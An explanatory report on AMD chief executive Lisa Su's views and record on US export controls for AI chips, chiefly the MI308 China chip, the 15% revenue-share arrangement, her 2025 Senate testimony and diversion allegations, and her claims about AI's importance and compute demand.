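# Lisa Su on AI chips, export controls and the importance of AI

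## Lisa Su, AMD and the AI chip made for China

Lisa Su is an American electrical engineer and the chief executive of Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), a chip designer based in Santa Clara, California. Born in Taiwan in 1969, she grew up in New York and earned a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for research on semiconductor devices. She worked briefly at Texas Instruments, then spent more than a decade at IBM, where she worked on replacing the aluminium wiring inside chips with copper. After several years at the chipmaker Freescale, she joined AMD in 2012 and became chief executive in October 2014, a year in which the company lost money. In 2025 its revenue was $34.6 billion.

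Part of that revenue comes from AI accelerators, which are processors built to train and run AI models. The arithmetic involved is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor does this a few steps at a time, while an accelerator does thousands of the multiplications at once. AMD's accelerators, sold as Instinct, compete mainly with those of Nvidia, which has a far larger share of the market. Since 2022 the US government has limited sales of the most powerful accelerators to China, one of AMD's biggest markets. Su has commented on these limits throughout, both as an engineer who knows the product and as the head of a company that loses sales when they tighten. The history of one chip, the MI308, shows roughly how much AMD has had at stake.

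AMD does not make its own chips. Its annual report for 2025, *Form 10-K*, names Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) as the producer of the silicon wafers for its high-performance products. TSMC does most of its manufacturing in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. A blockade or an earthquake there would stop AMD's supply, whatever the export rules allowed. Su wants to manufacture in more than one place, including the United States. According to HotHardware's *AMD CEO Dr. Lisa Su Discusses NVIDIA Rivalry, AI Strategy And More*, she "absolutely, 100%" believes that bringing chip production back to the country is vital, but concedes that the higher price is a barrier. In April 2025 AMD announced that it had validated one of its server processors at TSMC's new plant in Arizona. This only partly solves the problem, because AMD still depends on TSMC, and the partners that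 package and test its finished chips are in the Asia-Pacific region.

### How a licence rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces American export controls. It sets a performance threshold for accelerators. A company must get an export licence before selling a chip above the threshold to a Chinese buyer, and BIS can refuse the licence, delay it or attach conditions. Companies can generally sell chips below the threshold without one.

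The version of the rule that BIS issued in October 2023 scores a chip mainly by its "total processing performance":

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers processed

A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers therefore scores 600 × 8 = 4,800. A score of 4,800 or more triggers the licence requirement. Lower limits apply to chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area of silicon, because buyers could otherwise avoid the rule by wiring many small chips together.

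Because the threshold is published, chip designers can take a strong accelerator, weaken it until it scores just under the limit, and sell it in China. Such a product is called a compliance chip. A chip takes years to design and months to manufacture, but BIS can move the threshold or add a new requirement almost overnight. AMD warns its shareholders that even if products fall below the current thresholds, "BIS could determine they are subject to licensing requirements". If BIS does so after production has begun, the company is left with stock that it designed for China and cannot ship there without a license.

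The first round of controls came in October 2022. Su told a conference that month that the new restrictions "probably" would not affect AMD much in the short term, Fortune (2022) reported. She was right, mostly because AMD had only a small foothold in the Chinese market for AI chips, where Nvidia held a large share. Nvidia immediately responded with a weakened model for China, but the stricter rules of October 2023 also restricted that model.

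AMD's own attempt ran into trouble earlier in the process. In March 2024, Lee and Hawkins (2024) reported in *AMD, like Nvidia, tried to make a weaker chip* that AMD had designed an accelerator for China, the MI309, and had hoped the Commerce Department would clear it. Officials replied that it was still too powerful and that AMD would need a licence. Their sources were unnamed, AMD had no immediate comment, and BIS declined to comment. It was unclear whether AMD applied for the licence. Even so, the report fits Nvidia's earlier experience, in which designing a chip to satisfy the rules did not guarantee that the company could sell it.

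### The MI308 and the cost of a moved line

AMD built the MI308 to satisfy the export thresholds then in force and sold it in China until April 2025, when the Trump administration introduced a licence requirement that covered both it and Nvidia's comparable H20. AMD had no licence, so sales stopped.

One measure of the damage is the charge of about $800 million that AMD recorded in the second quarter of 2025 for what its *Form 10-K/A* (2026) calls "inventory and related charges". A company must write down the value of stock it no longer expects to sell, and the write-down counts as a cost even though no cash leaves the company that day. AMD reported an operating loss of $134 million for the quarter on revenue of $7.7 billion. Without the charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $670 million.

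The second figure is AMD's estimate of lost sales, which Quartz's *The new bottleneck in the AI race* (2025) gives as $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion of revenue for 2025, most of it in the second and third quarters. That is between 4% and 5% of AMD's actual revenue for the year. Adding the two figures would overstate the loss, because the $800 million includes the cost of chips whose sale would have produced some of the missing revenue.

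The estimate of lost sales also deserves more caution than the charge, because it comes from AMD and assumes that Chinese customers would have kept buying. AMD lists three conditions for selling the MI308 in China, and Washington controls only one of them, the licences. The other two are customer demand and China's import rules.

In July 2025 the administration partly reversed course and said it would review licence applications for the MI308 and the H20, but this did not reopen the market in practice. Quartz reported that Su told investors in August that approvals could take "a few quarters". The Commerce Department was then facing what officials described as its worst backlog in decades. According to AMD's transcript of the same call, Su said the restrictions had "effectively eliminated MI308 sales to China".

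By November AMD had some licences, and Su was now cautious about customer demand rather than Washington's decisions. TrendForce, summarising her remarks to investors, reported that AMD was still assessing demand and had left MI308 sales out of its fourth-quarter forecast. AMD was holding part-finished chips that it could complete if the market opened.

### The 15% payment

In August 2025, Lowenkron and Sasso (2025) reported in *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue* that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from licensed chips in exchange for export licences. The report relied on a single unnamed source, but President Trump publicly confirmed the unusual arrangement that month.

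Cherney and Nellis reported for Reuters that Su spoke about the chips at a *Wired* magazine event in San Francisco on 4 December 2025. She said that AMD had licences to ship some MI308 chips to China and was prepared to pay the 15% if it shipped them.

A share of revenue costs a seller more than the percentage suggests, because it comes off the top, before the seller has covered the cost of making the product. Suppose AMD sells $100 worth of MI308 chips at a gross margin of 50%, an assumed figure close to the margin of the company as a whole:

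| | Without the payment | With the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $100 | $100 |
| Cost of making the chips | $50 | $50 |
| Payment to the government | $0 | $15 |
| Left for AMD | $50 | $35 |

The payment takes 15% of the sales but 30% of the gross profit. To keep its $50 of gross profit, AMD would have to raise the price of the same chips from $100 to about $117.65, an increase of nearly 18%, which would give Chinese buyers more reason to look at local suppliers. But the $35 left after the payment is much better than nothing, which was the alternative for chips AMD had already built and written down. Su's willingness to pay is therefore easy to understand as a commercial decision, but it is little evidence of whether she thought the arrangement was good policy. Two months later, AMD told its shareholders that any request for such a payment could expose it to litigation, raise its costs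 and harm its competitive position.

The US Constitution forbids the government to tax exports: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Cherney and Nellis noted that some legal experts argued the 15% payment fell under this clause. A defender of the arrangement could answer that the companies agreed to it, or that the payment was a fee for a service. The fee argument is weak. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because the government based it on the cargo's value rather than the exporter's use of the harbour. The 15% payment is similarly based on revenue rather than use of a service. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which BIS issues licences, also prohibits fees for processing a licence application. The consent argument is harder to dismiss, if only because the companies best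 placed to sue wanted the licences.

It is unclear whether AMD ever paid. In its February 2026 filings, the company said that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving the 15%, but that the government had published no regulation requiring it. By then, AMD had already shipped licensed chips.

The government meanwhile found another way to take a share. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger accelerator than the H20, to approved customers in China if 25% went to the United States, and he offered AMD the same approach. In January 2026 he signed a proclamation that placed a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips. A chip made in Taiwan that enters the United States before going on to China can incur the charge as an import, and the ban on export taxes does not plainly apply to import charges. The tariff is the closest successor to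 the revenue share, but it did not formally replace it. In its February filings, AMD still treated the 15% on the MI308 as an open question.

### Sales and rules up to December 2026

AMD began shipping the MI308 again in the last quarter of 2025 and put its revenue from those shipments at about $390 million. On 4 December, Su spoke of the shipments conditionally. If that meant they had not yet begun, AMD made the sales in little more than three weeks, since its quarter ended on 27 December. The company also reversed about $360 million of the earlier charge, leaving a net cost of about $440 million for the year.

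The recovery was brief. AMD forecast about $100 million of MI308 sales to China for the first quarter of 2026 and assumed none after that, according to MarketBeat's (2026) summary of management's guidance. When asked in February about the future of the Chinese market, Su answered, "We're still waiting" (Sun, 2026, *AMD Returns to China, Reporting $390 Million in Q4 Revenue*). The table compares the sales and forecasts with AMD's total revenue.

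| Quarter | AMD's total revenue | MI308 revenue from China |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | $7.7 billion | Close to none |
| Q3 2025 | $9.2 billion | None |
| Q4 2025 | $10.3 billion | About $390 million |
| Q1 2026 | $10.3 billion | About $100 million (forecast) |
| Q2 2026 | $11.5 billion | None assumed in the February forecast |
| Q3 2026 | $13.4 billion | None assumed in the February forecast |

The MI308 brought in just under 4% of AMD's revenue in the chip's best quarter after the reopening. AMD later reached record revenue without counting on MI308 sales, because demand for its accelerators outside China had grown quickly enough to make up for the sales it lost there.

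AMD's *Segment Reporting*, a table in its annual accounts, lists sales to customers in China and Hong Kong at $7.75 billion in 2025, or 22% of its total sales, compared with 24% in 2024 and 15% in 2023. These percentages are approximate because AMD assigns sales by billing address, and the chips may end up elsewhere. The fourth-quarter MI308 shipments come to only about 5% of the 2025 figure, and for roughly half the year AMD could hardly sell the chip in China. Most of its Chinese revenue must therefore come from other products, such as processors for personal computers and servers. A general breakdown in trade would put far more of AMD's business at risk than the accelerator rules have. AMD also appears to be adjusting its ambitions in China towards these other products. DIGITIMES's *AMD pivots to China developer ecosystems as Nvidia retreats* (2026) describes a shift towards AI-capable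 personal computers, local developers and partnerships with universities.

The rules kept changing while sales dwindled. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences for chips of the H200's class case by case, where it had previously presumed that it would refuse. Four months later it had to clear up confusion that the government had created about older restrictions on China. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which would have capped accelerator sales to most countries, had also moved some of those restrictions to a different part of the regulations. When the administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, exporters began to ask whether the restrictions it had moved had lapsed too. If they had, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia could buy the strongest American accelerators without a licence.

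Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) quotes BIS guidance of 31 May 2026, which says that a seller "must continue to obtain an export license" when the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China. The word "continue" matters legally because BIS maintained that the requirement had applied since November 2023, which would leave companies that had sold to such subsidiaries in the meantime exposed to penalties. Some administration officials privately disagreed and thought the government had left a real gap. For AMD, the dispute concerned its full-strength accelerators, such as the MI350 series, more than the MI308, which it had weakened for China. The MI350 series is among the chips that need a licence when the buyer has a Chinese parent. AMD's position was fairly clear, since its annual report, filed months before the guidance, already described the 2023 controls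 as covering customers with a Chinese parent.

Besides using chips through a subsidiary abroad, a Chinese company can rent time on accelerators that someone else owns in a data centre outside China. "BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access", by the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026), describes a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chip sellers can no longer determine whether a sale needs a licence from the buyer's address and ownership alone, so AMD now also has reason to ask whom its customers serve.

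On the day that rule took effect, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the government's licensing records for Nvidia and AMD. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Both companies are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the department added some of the approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences. Being on that list does not in itself bar a company from buying American chips. A separate register,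 the Entity List, restricts such purchases, and companies on it may receive controlled American technology only under licence.

These numbers count approvals rather than sales. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the approvals run from December 2025 to May 2026 and that the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped". The published totals combine the two companies, so they do not show how many of the chips were AMD's. They are consistent with the $390 million that AMD earned at the end of 2025, because Su had told investors in November that the company already held some licences, which predate the records.

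## Lisa Su's argument on export controls

On 8 May 2025, a month after a new licence requirement stopped AMD's sales of the MI308, Su testified to the Senate Commerce Committee alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Michael Intrator of the data-centre company CoreWeave. The Trump administration had just confirmed that it would rescind the AI diffusion rule, and senators wanted to know what should replace it. Su's written statement, Su (2025), *Testimony for the Record*, has one paragraph on exports. She said more in her oral answers and in later written replies, which appear in the official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025). Her argument has four premises:

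1. American companies make the best AI chips.
2. Countries that cannot get American chips will buy others, which will improve with use.
3. Wide adoption attracts developers, whose work improves American products and enlarges the lead.
4. The government can protect national security and still supply America's allies.

Su concluded that export rules should be "simple, easy to follow, easy to enforce" and should help other countries build on American technology. She agreed that "some restrictions are necessary".

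### How large the American lead is

When Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, asked who was winning the AI race, Su limited her answer to chips. She said America was ahead but China was "certainly catching up".

Later estimates support the first half of that answer better than the second. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, told the Senate Banking Committee in *AI and the American Dream* that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. He also cited an estimate that output in 2026 would be equivalent to about 6.9 million Nvidia B300 accelerators for the United States and between 62,000 and 160,000 for Huawei. These figures come from analysts who favour export controls, but even a large error would leave Huawei far behind.

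The lead is partly a result of the controls, however. Allen (2025), a former Defense Department strategist, recalled in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that Huawei launched an AI accelerator in 2019 using a generation of manufacturing that Nvidia's accelerators did not reach until 2020. TSMC made Huawei's chip. Washington then cut Huawei off from TSMC, and other controls kept Chinese chipmakers from buying the machines they needed for later generations. Su treated the American lead as a reason to sell widely, but it is also a reason to keep the controls on China, to the extent that they produced it.

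### Whether refused buyers create a rival

Su warned that partners without access to American platforms would adopt alternatives that "may be less advanced today but will mature over time". Sales would help these alternatives mature, because a chipmaker with paying customers learns where its products fail, earns money for the next design and gains programmers who write software for its hardware. Smith cited Huawei as a precedent, telling the senators that its telecoms equipment, which the Chinese government subsidised, spread through the developing world and became hard to replace.

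The comparison is weakest on supply. A government that cannot buy from AMD can turn to Huawei only if Huawei has chips to spare, and Chinese AI companies already complain that they cannot get enough. Huawei had no such manufacturing limit when it was building its telecoms business. Su's prediction is therefore more convincing over ten years than over two, and it depends on whether China learns to make advanced chips in volume. Feith said China was still buying enormous quantities of chipmaking machinery from Japanese, Dutch and American suppliers, which is some reason to think it might.

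Ahmed (2026), in *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions, China is building its own*, described a Chinese chip market developing while U.S. policy shifted, with Russia as a possible trading partner. That fits Su's prediction about China. Russia is a poor test of the prediction, though, because nothing she proposed would let Russia buy American chips.

Su told Senator Andy Kim that more users bring more developers, who improve the technology and so extend the lead. This works through software, because programmers tune their code to a particular chip, and the more code they write, the more it costs a customer to switch suppliers. Nvidia has gained most from this effect, and AMD has spent years trying to overcome it. Su prefers open standards, which make switching easier. That suits AMD as the challenger, but it would also make it easier for a foreign customer to replace American chips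 with Chinese ones.

### What a country can do without the best chips

Su also told Cruz that "you can get a lot done" without the best chips. Discussing DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose open-weight model had alarmed American investors that January, she said that engineers who face constraints find other ways of doing things.

This weakens the case for controls. If good engineering can make up for inferior hardware, refusing to sell better chips costs American companies revenue and adds little to the country's security. But it also weakens Su's claim about adoption, because a customer that can manage with inferior chips doesn't depend on American ones and can switch when a cheaper supplier appears or its government tells it to. Selling chips designed to comply with the controls also becomes harder to defend, since the MI308 may still be enough for the work Washington hopes to prevent.

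Much depends on how large the penalty is. According to Allen, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. At that ratio, a job that occupies 10,000 chips for a month in America would occupy the same number of chips for two to four months in China. The Chinese company can still do the work, as Su said, but much less of it in a year. Liang also said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". A Tencent executive made a similar complaint in the month Su testified.

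Executives who want the controls lifted have a reason to exaggerate the harm, so smuggling is stronger evidence of it. Feith cited an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 accelerators into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, about 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power at the time. Companies would be unlikely to risk smuggling on that scale for hardware they could easily do without. The same figures also show that the controls fail to stop a large number of chips from reaching China.

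### From third countries to China

Su's written statement referred to "international partners", and she told Senator Maria Cantwell that she meant allies "in the very broadest sense". She did not argue at the hearing for selling accelerators to China. But her argument would justify AMD's sales of the MI308 only if it also held for China.

The argument applies poorly to China. Allen pointed out that Chinese chipmakers have heavy government support and a home market large enough to achieve economies of scale without exports. The Chinese government had also ordered its agencies and many state-owned companies to remove foreign technology within three years, an order that predated the American controls on AI chips. Chinese buyers may therefore have to give up American chips even if they work well, while Saudi or Indian buyers might keep them for that reason.

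Foreign companies can also strengthen their future competitors by doing business in China. Allen's example was Tesla, which built a network of Chinese suppliers for its Shanghai factory. Those suppliers now also serve Tesla's Chinese rivals. China came to dominate solar panels without American export controls to provoke it.

Allen did find some evidence for Su's argument. American action against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018 convinced Chinese leaders that they could not rely on foreign chips. The memory-chip maker YMTC began replacing its American suppliers in 2019, before any significant controls applied to it, and the effort occupied more than 800 people. He concluded that controls had increased China's desire for self-sufficiency, which is different from increasing its ability to achieve it.

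The strongest case for selling to China, that each American chip takes a sale from Huawei, holds only if Huawei has chips it cannot sell. If Huawei can already sell everything it makes, an MI308 adds to China's computing power without reducing Huawei's sales. The 2026 estimates suggest Huawei's output is so low that most American sales would probably add to the total. Feith made the related objection that Chinese companies could use American chips to train models and build cloud services, then sell these abroad in competition with American ones. American software companies could then lose more customers than AMD gained.

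### Saudi Arabia as the hard case

Five days after the hearing, AMD and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced plans to invest up to $10 billion in 500 megawatts of computing capacity over five years, in Saudi Arabia and the United States. In November 2025 they announced a joint venture with the network-equipment maker Cisco that aims for up to one gigawatt by 2030.

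Saudi Arabia is a close American security partner without a mutual defence treaty, and it also does a lot of business with China, including with Huawei. It has money and energy and wants to build quickly, so it is the kind of buyer Su feared losing. Yet Huawei would have struggled to fill the order. If each accelerator needs about two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 500 megawatts would run about 250,000. That is more than the highest estimate of Huawei's total output for 2026, although the deal is spread over five years. The United States could therefore ask for a lot in return for its chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

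The main risk is that Chinese companies will rent the computing power. Feith named the Middle East among the places where they could do this, and complained in June 2026 that no rule prevented it. The November 2026 licensing rule for data centres that serve Chinese companies closes much of that gap, but officials still have to find out who is using a machine thousands of miles away.

At the hearing, Smith and Altman were more specific than Su about how to manage such deals. Smith wanted to let even the most advanced chips go abroad if a trusted provider ran the data centre, met security standards and kept the Chinese military from using it. Altman wanted to keep the training of the most important models in the United States and build centres abroad mainly to run finished models. Su said "the devil is in the details" and left most of them to later talks between industry and government.

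Su's call for simple rules makes those details harder to settle. She is right that companies need clear and stable rules, as AMD's experience with the MI308 showed. But a rule that lets American companies sell to almost everyone except China will probably be complicated, because it has to cover foreign subsidiaries and rented servers as well as direct sales.

### The security side of the balance

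Su asked the government to balance security against adoption, but she said much more about adoption. Senator Brian Schatz asked her in writing what the greatest national security threat from China's use of AI was. She replied that AMD "is not in a position to identify or prioritize national security threats". When he asked what should be done about such threats, she referred him to the export regulations and AMD's programme for complying with them.

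Su's reply is defensible, since a chip company lacks access to the government's intelligence and many people would be uneasy if it set security policy. But Intrator answered the same question directly, citing China's use of civilian technology for military purposes and its effort to shape AI rules worldwide. Su also had more experience advising the government than her answer suggests. She joined President Biden's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology in 2021, and in 2024 the Department of Homeland Security appointed her to a board on the safety and security of AI in critical infrastructure.

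In her reply, Su explains the benefits of a sale but declines to assess the harm it might do, so she cannot show that the benefits outweigh the harm. Her testimony is useful evidence on how customers choose chips, but much weaker evidence on how many chips America should let China have.

### Whether AMD can know its customers

Su described AMD's checks to Schatz in detail. Every order goes through an export compliance review. Software blocks sales to people and companies on government sanctions lists, to prohibited places, and for prohibited uses. AMD screens prospective customers with commercial databases, investigates further if it finds warning signs, and collects sales records from distributors to learn who their customers are. All employees take compliance training each year, and specialists in six countries run the programme.

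These checks are most effective at the first sale. A distributor's records can identify its own customer, but that customer may resell the product. Two controversies in late 2026 concerned AMD products or software found in China, possibly after several resales.

In September, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, accused AMD of selling a restricted chip cheaply in China and said the American government should investigate it for treason (Shilov, 2026, *Leading semiconductor analyst says AMD should be investigated for 'treason'*). The chip processes radio signals and is useful in radar as well as in civilian communications. Selling it to China requires an export licence, which BIS almost never grants. A Chinese company was raising money from the public for a device built around the chip. 凤凰网's *分析师向AMD开炮* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the prices that caused the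 outcry. The official American price was $36,000, and American companies buying in bulk paid about $4,000 to $5,000, but the Chinese project was reportedly quoted about $1,000.

Patel's evidence showed that a Chinese company was advertising a product containing the chip, and the quote suggested that the company had a supplier, but the evidence did not show that the supplier was AMD. AMD said that it had made no direct sale or shipment, that any shipment to a restricted region broke its policies, and that it investigates suspected diversion. The chip had been in volume production since 2020, and many companies around the world had bought it. An exception in the rules also allows sales without a licence to commercial buyers in some other countries, so the chips could have left the United States legally before someone sent them on to China. The low price is odd if AMD was the seller, since buyers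 in America and Europe were waiting 40 to 52 weeks for the same part.

Hunterbrook Media made the other accusation on 19 November, about IEIT Systems, a Chinese server maker that the Commerce Department had put on the Entity List in March 2025. Hunterbrook examined the software updates that IEIT publishes for its servers. According to EconoTimes' *AMD Firmware Appeared in Updates From China-Listed IEIT, Report Says* (2026), Hunterbrook found at least six newer versions of AMD's firmware in updates released after the listing. Firmware is the low-level code that starts a processor and prepares it to run other software. The latest update, from October 2026, contained code that AMD had released after the restrictions took effect.

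Hunterbrook also found nearly identical firmware at three other server makers, in China, Singapore and California. China Money Network's *AMD Shares Slide as China Firmware Allegations Put Lisa Su Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the files were 99.94% identical and that the audited accounts of the Singapore company, Kaytus, name IEIT as its ultimate holding company. The match suggests a common source, and the code could plausibly have passed through Kaytus. But Hunterbrook did not establish whether AMD, a distributor or another technology company passed on the code, or whether the sender had a licence. *AMD Shares Plunge 8% After Short Seller Says Its Firmware Kept Reaching* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hunterbrook conceded it could not prove an export violation and that AMD rejected its claims.

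Hunterbrook's affiliated investment fund had bet against AMD's shares, which closed 7.7% lower that day. The bet is a good reason to be careful with Hunterbrook's interpretation, though other engineers can check its claims about the files.

Neither case proves that AMD broke the law or that Su misled the Senate about the company's checks, but both suggest that even conscientious checks by a company may not be enough. Su told Schatz that effective enforcement needs rigorous oversight across the supply chain and a government with sufficient resources. The government has often been slow to act. Feith complained in June 2026 that Commerce was on course to add fewer names to the Entity List than in any year of the past decade. In November, Commerce added Megaspeed and six affiliates over concerns that they had diverted accelerators to China (Shilov, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential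 loophole for lower-performance chips*). Bloomberg had published smuggling concerns about Megaspeed almost a year earlier.

Some transfers of technology fall outside such checks. In 2015, a year after Su became chief executive, AMD agreed to sell most of its chip-packaging operations to a Chinese company and kept a 15% stake. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* says that China's state chip fund supplied about three quarters of the money, and that the US panel that screens foreign investment did not review the deal. Packaging was routine then, but it has since become essential to accelerators, which combine several pieces of silicon in one product. Su told the Senate in 2025 that the concentration of advanced packaging in Asia was "a growing risk". The sale broke no export rule, but it illustrates her point that technology that looks unimportant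 today can mature.

### Su, Jensen Huang and Congress

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, was much blunter than Su. In May 2025, two weeks after her testimony, he told reporters in Taiwan that the export controls had been "a failure" because they had cost Nvidia market share and encouraged Chinese competitors. At the Senate hearing, Cruz had summarised Nvidia's position as wanting American chips everywhere, "even in China". Su began her reply by saying that some restrictions were needed.

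The two companies behaved more alike than their leaders sounded, since both made compliance chips for China and accepted the revenue share. Su's milder tone may reflect real agreement with some of the controls. It also suited AMD, which had less to lose in the Chinese accelerator market and more to gain from appearing cooperative. On 12 November 2026 Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as chief executive and from the board with immediate effect. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive, and the company gave no reason for his departure, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (2026).

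Congress may settle some of the questions that Su left open. The Chip Security Act, one of the bills Feith urged the Senate to pass, would require makers of advanced chips to build in ways to detect and prevent diversion. That would extend AMD's responsibility well beyond the first sale. Another, the AI Overwatch Act, would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress before approving sensitive sales to adversaries, and would speed up exports to trusted partners. Su asked for something close to the faster exports, but the notification requirement could make licences for China slower and less predictable. On 3 December 2026 Congress was still considering stricter chip controls for its annual defence bill, and lawmakers were seeking President Trump's approval, according to The Washington Sun's "Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls" (December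 2026).

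## Her claim that AI is the most important technology

Su's argument for exporting American chips depends on AI being important enough for countries to compete over. She has stressed AI's importance since 2023, but her wording has changed. At a conference in March 2023 she called AI the most important thing of the next ten years, according to Wccftech's *AMD CEO, Dr. Lisa Su on AI* (2023). That December, at the launch of AMD's MI300 accelerators, she called it "the single most transformational technology over the last 50 years" and said that only the internet had come close, as recorded in GuruFocus' *Advanced Micro Devices Inc Instinct MI300 Accelerator Launch Event* (2023).

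Su's standard claim became that AI is the most important technology of the last fifty years. At the SXSW festival in March 2024, she ranked AI above the internet, personal computers and mobile phones, according to Fierce Electronics' *AMD's Su comes to SXSW to tout AI PCs and more*. She told the Senate in May 2025 that AI was "the most transformative technology of our time", without giving a number of years. At the CES trade show in January 2026, she returned to the fifty-year claim, as Brand Innovators' *AI is the most important technology of the last 50 years* reported.

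Su's claim that AI is the most important technology of the last 50 years is smaller than it sounds. Counting back from 2023, the period starts in 1973, two years after Intel began selling the first commercial microprocessor, so it excludes the invention on which AMD's whole business rests, as well as electricity and antibiotics. The claim is still a large one, because the period includes the internet.

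### What "most important" could mean

Su's later remarks weaken her claim if she means that AI has already changed the world more than the internet did. "We are still so so early in the process," she told London Tech Week in June 2026, referring to research on new models, AI in science and companies' use of AI, according to TechRadar's *AMD CEO Dr Lisa Su explains how tech will "solve some of..."* (2026). If most of AI's effect is still to come, ranking it above the internet is a forecast. Her best evidence about the past is how quickly people adopted AI, but that shows how many people use it rather than how much it has changed their lives.

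She could also mean that AI will have the largest economic effect. She was more cautious about this at first, saying in December 2023 that it would take time to judge how AI affects productivity and the economy (SemiMedia, 2023). AMD's sales cannot establish whether this claim is true, because they measure what customers spend on AI and provide little evidence of what customers gain from it.

A third possibility is that AI has more power than other technologies to do good or harm. Most of Su's examples fit this reading, although nearly all of them concern benefits. In London she expressed hope that AI could improve energy efficiency, open up new areas of biology and speed up progress in medicine, according to Yicai's *AMD苏姿丰：AI行业仍处于"非常早期阶段"，计划增加20亿英镑对英投资* (2026).

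Su's most concrete scientific evidence only partly supports her claim about AI. She told the Senate that AMD chips powered the world's two fastest supercomputers, Frontier and El Capitan, and that such machines contributed to drug discovery, climate research and work on hypersonic flight. This is good evidence that fast computers matter to science and defence, but much of the work on these machines is simulation, in which a computer solves the equations of physics step by step. Scientists were running simulations long before the current AI boom, and the US government built El Capitan mainly to simulate nuclear weapons.

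Su's other main example is AI in everyday devices. At SXSW she held up a processor for "AI PCs", computers that run AI models themselves instead of sending the user's data to a data centre. She said this gives faster answers and keeps the data private. In her Senate statement she wanted AI to be "as accessible and dependable as electricity". This example supports a claim about how widely people will use AI, which matters most if her claim about AI's importance is read as an economic one.

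The boom in data centres is hindering this plan. In November 2026 Su told analysts that AMD was planning for industry-wide PC shipments to fall by a double-digit percentage in 2027, because memory and other components had become expensive, according to Kovar (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*. Prickett Morgan (2026), in *The Money AMD Is Chasing With Its Rackscale AI System Roadmaps*, attributed these rising prices to demand for AI processing that exceeds supply.

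### From importance to chip sales

Su argues that demand for compute will grow for years because AI is useful almost everywhere and more compute makes it more capable. She uses this argument to connect AI's importance to lasting profits for its suppliers, which importance alone does not guarantee. She made the link between compute and capability most strongly in London, where she said that "compute actually equates to intelligence". She added that entrepreneurs and developers ask for more compute whenever she sits down with them.

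There is good evidence that compute helps. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of many sizes and measured their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text. When neither data nor model size held the model back, they found roughly that:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Under this formula, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and cutting it by another 11% takes another tenfold increase. This is good for a chipmaker as long as customers think the next improvement is worth the price.

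The word "equates" leaves out the other things that go into a model. Better training methods and data can get more capability from the same chips, as Su had acknowledged in the Senate. Her slogan also leaves out whether anyone puts the intelligence to good use, though she raised this at the same event, saying that "technology is only as useful as the problems we solve". She qualified the slogan by saying that no single type of compute would suit every application. That is true, and it also serves the commercial interests of AMD, which sells ordinary processors and networking equipment as well as accelerators.

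Su supported the last step, growing demand, with figures at AMD's annual AI event in July 2026. Prickett Morgan reported her saying that the compute needed for training had grown fivefold every year since 2020. Over six years, that is a factor of more than 15,000. She also said the market was moving from training to inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. Inference made up about 40% of the accelerator market in 2024 and half in 2025, and she expected 60% in 2026.

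The move to inference matters because inference happens when someone uses a model, whereas training is done by a small number of companies hoping that a better model will make money. Su showed an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that AI models worldwide were processing 35 quadrillion tokens (words or parts of words) a month by February 2026. Usage on that scale is real demand, although providers give some of it away or sell it below cost. Prickett Morgan accepted that demand exceeded supply at the time, but warned that companies could build the capacity and the customers might not come.

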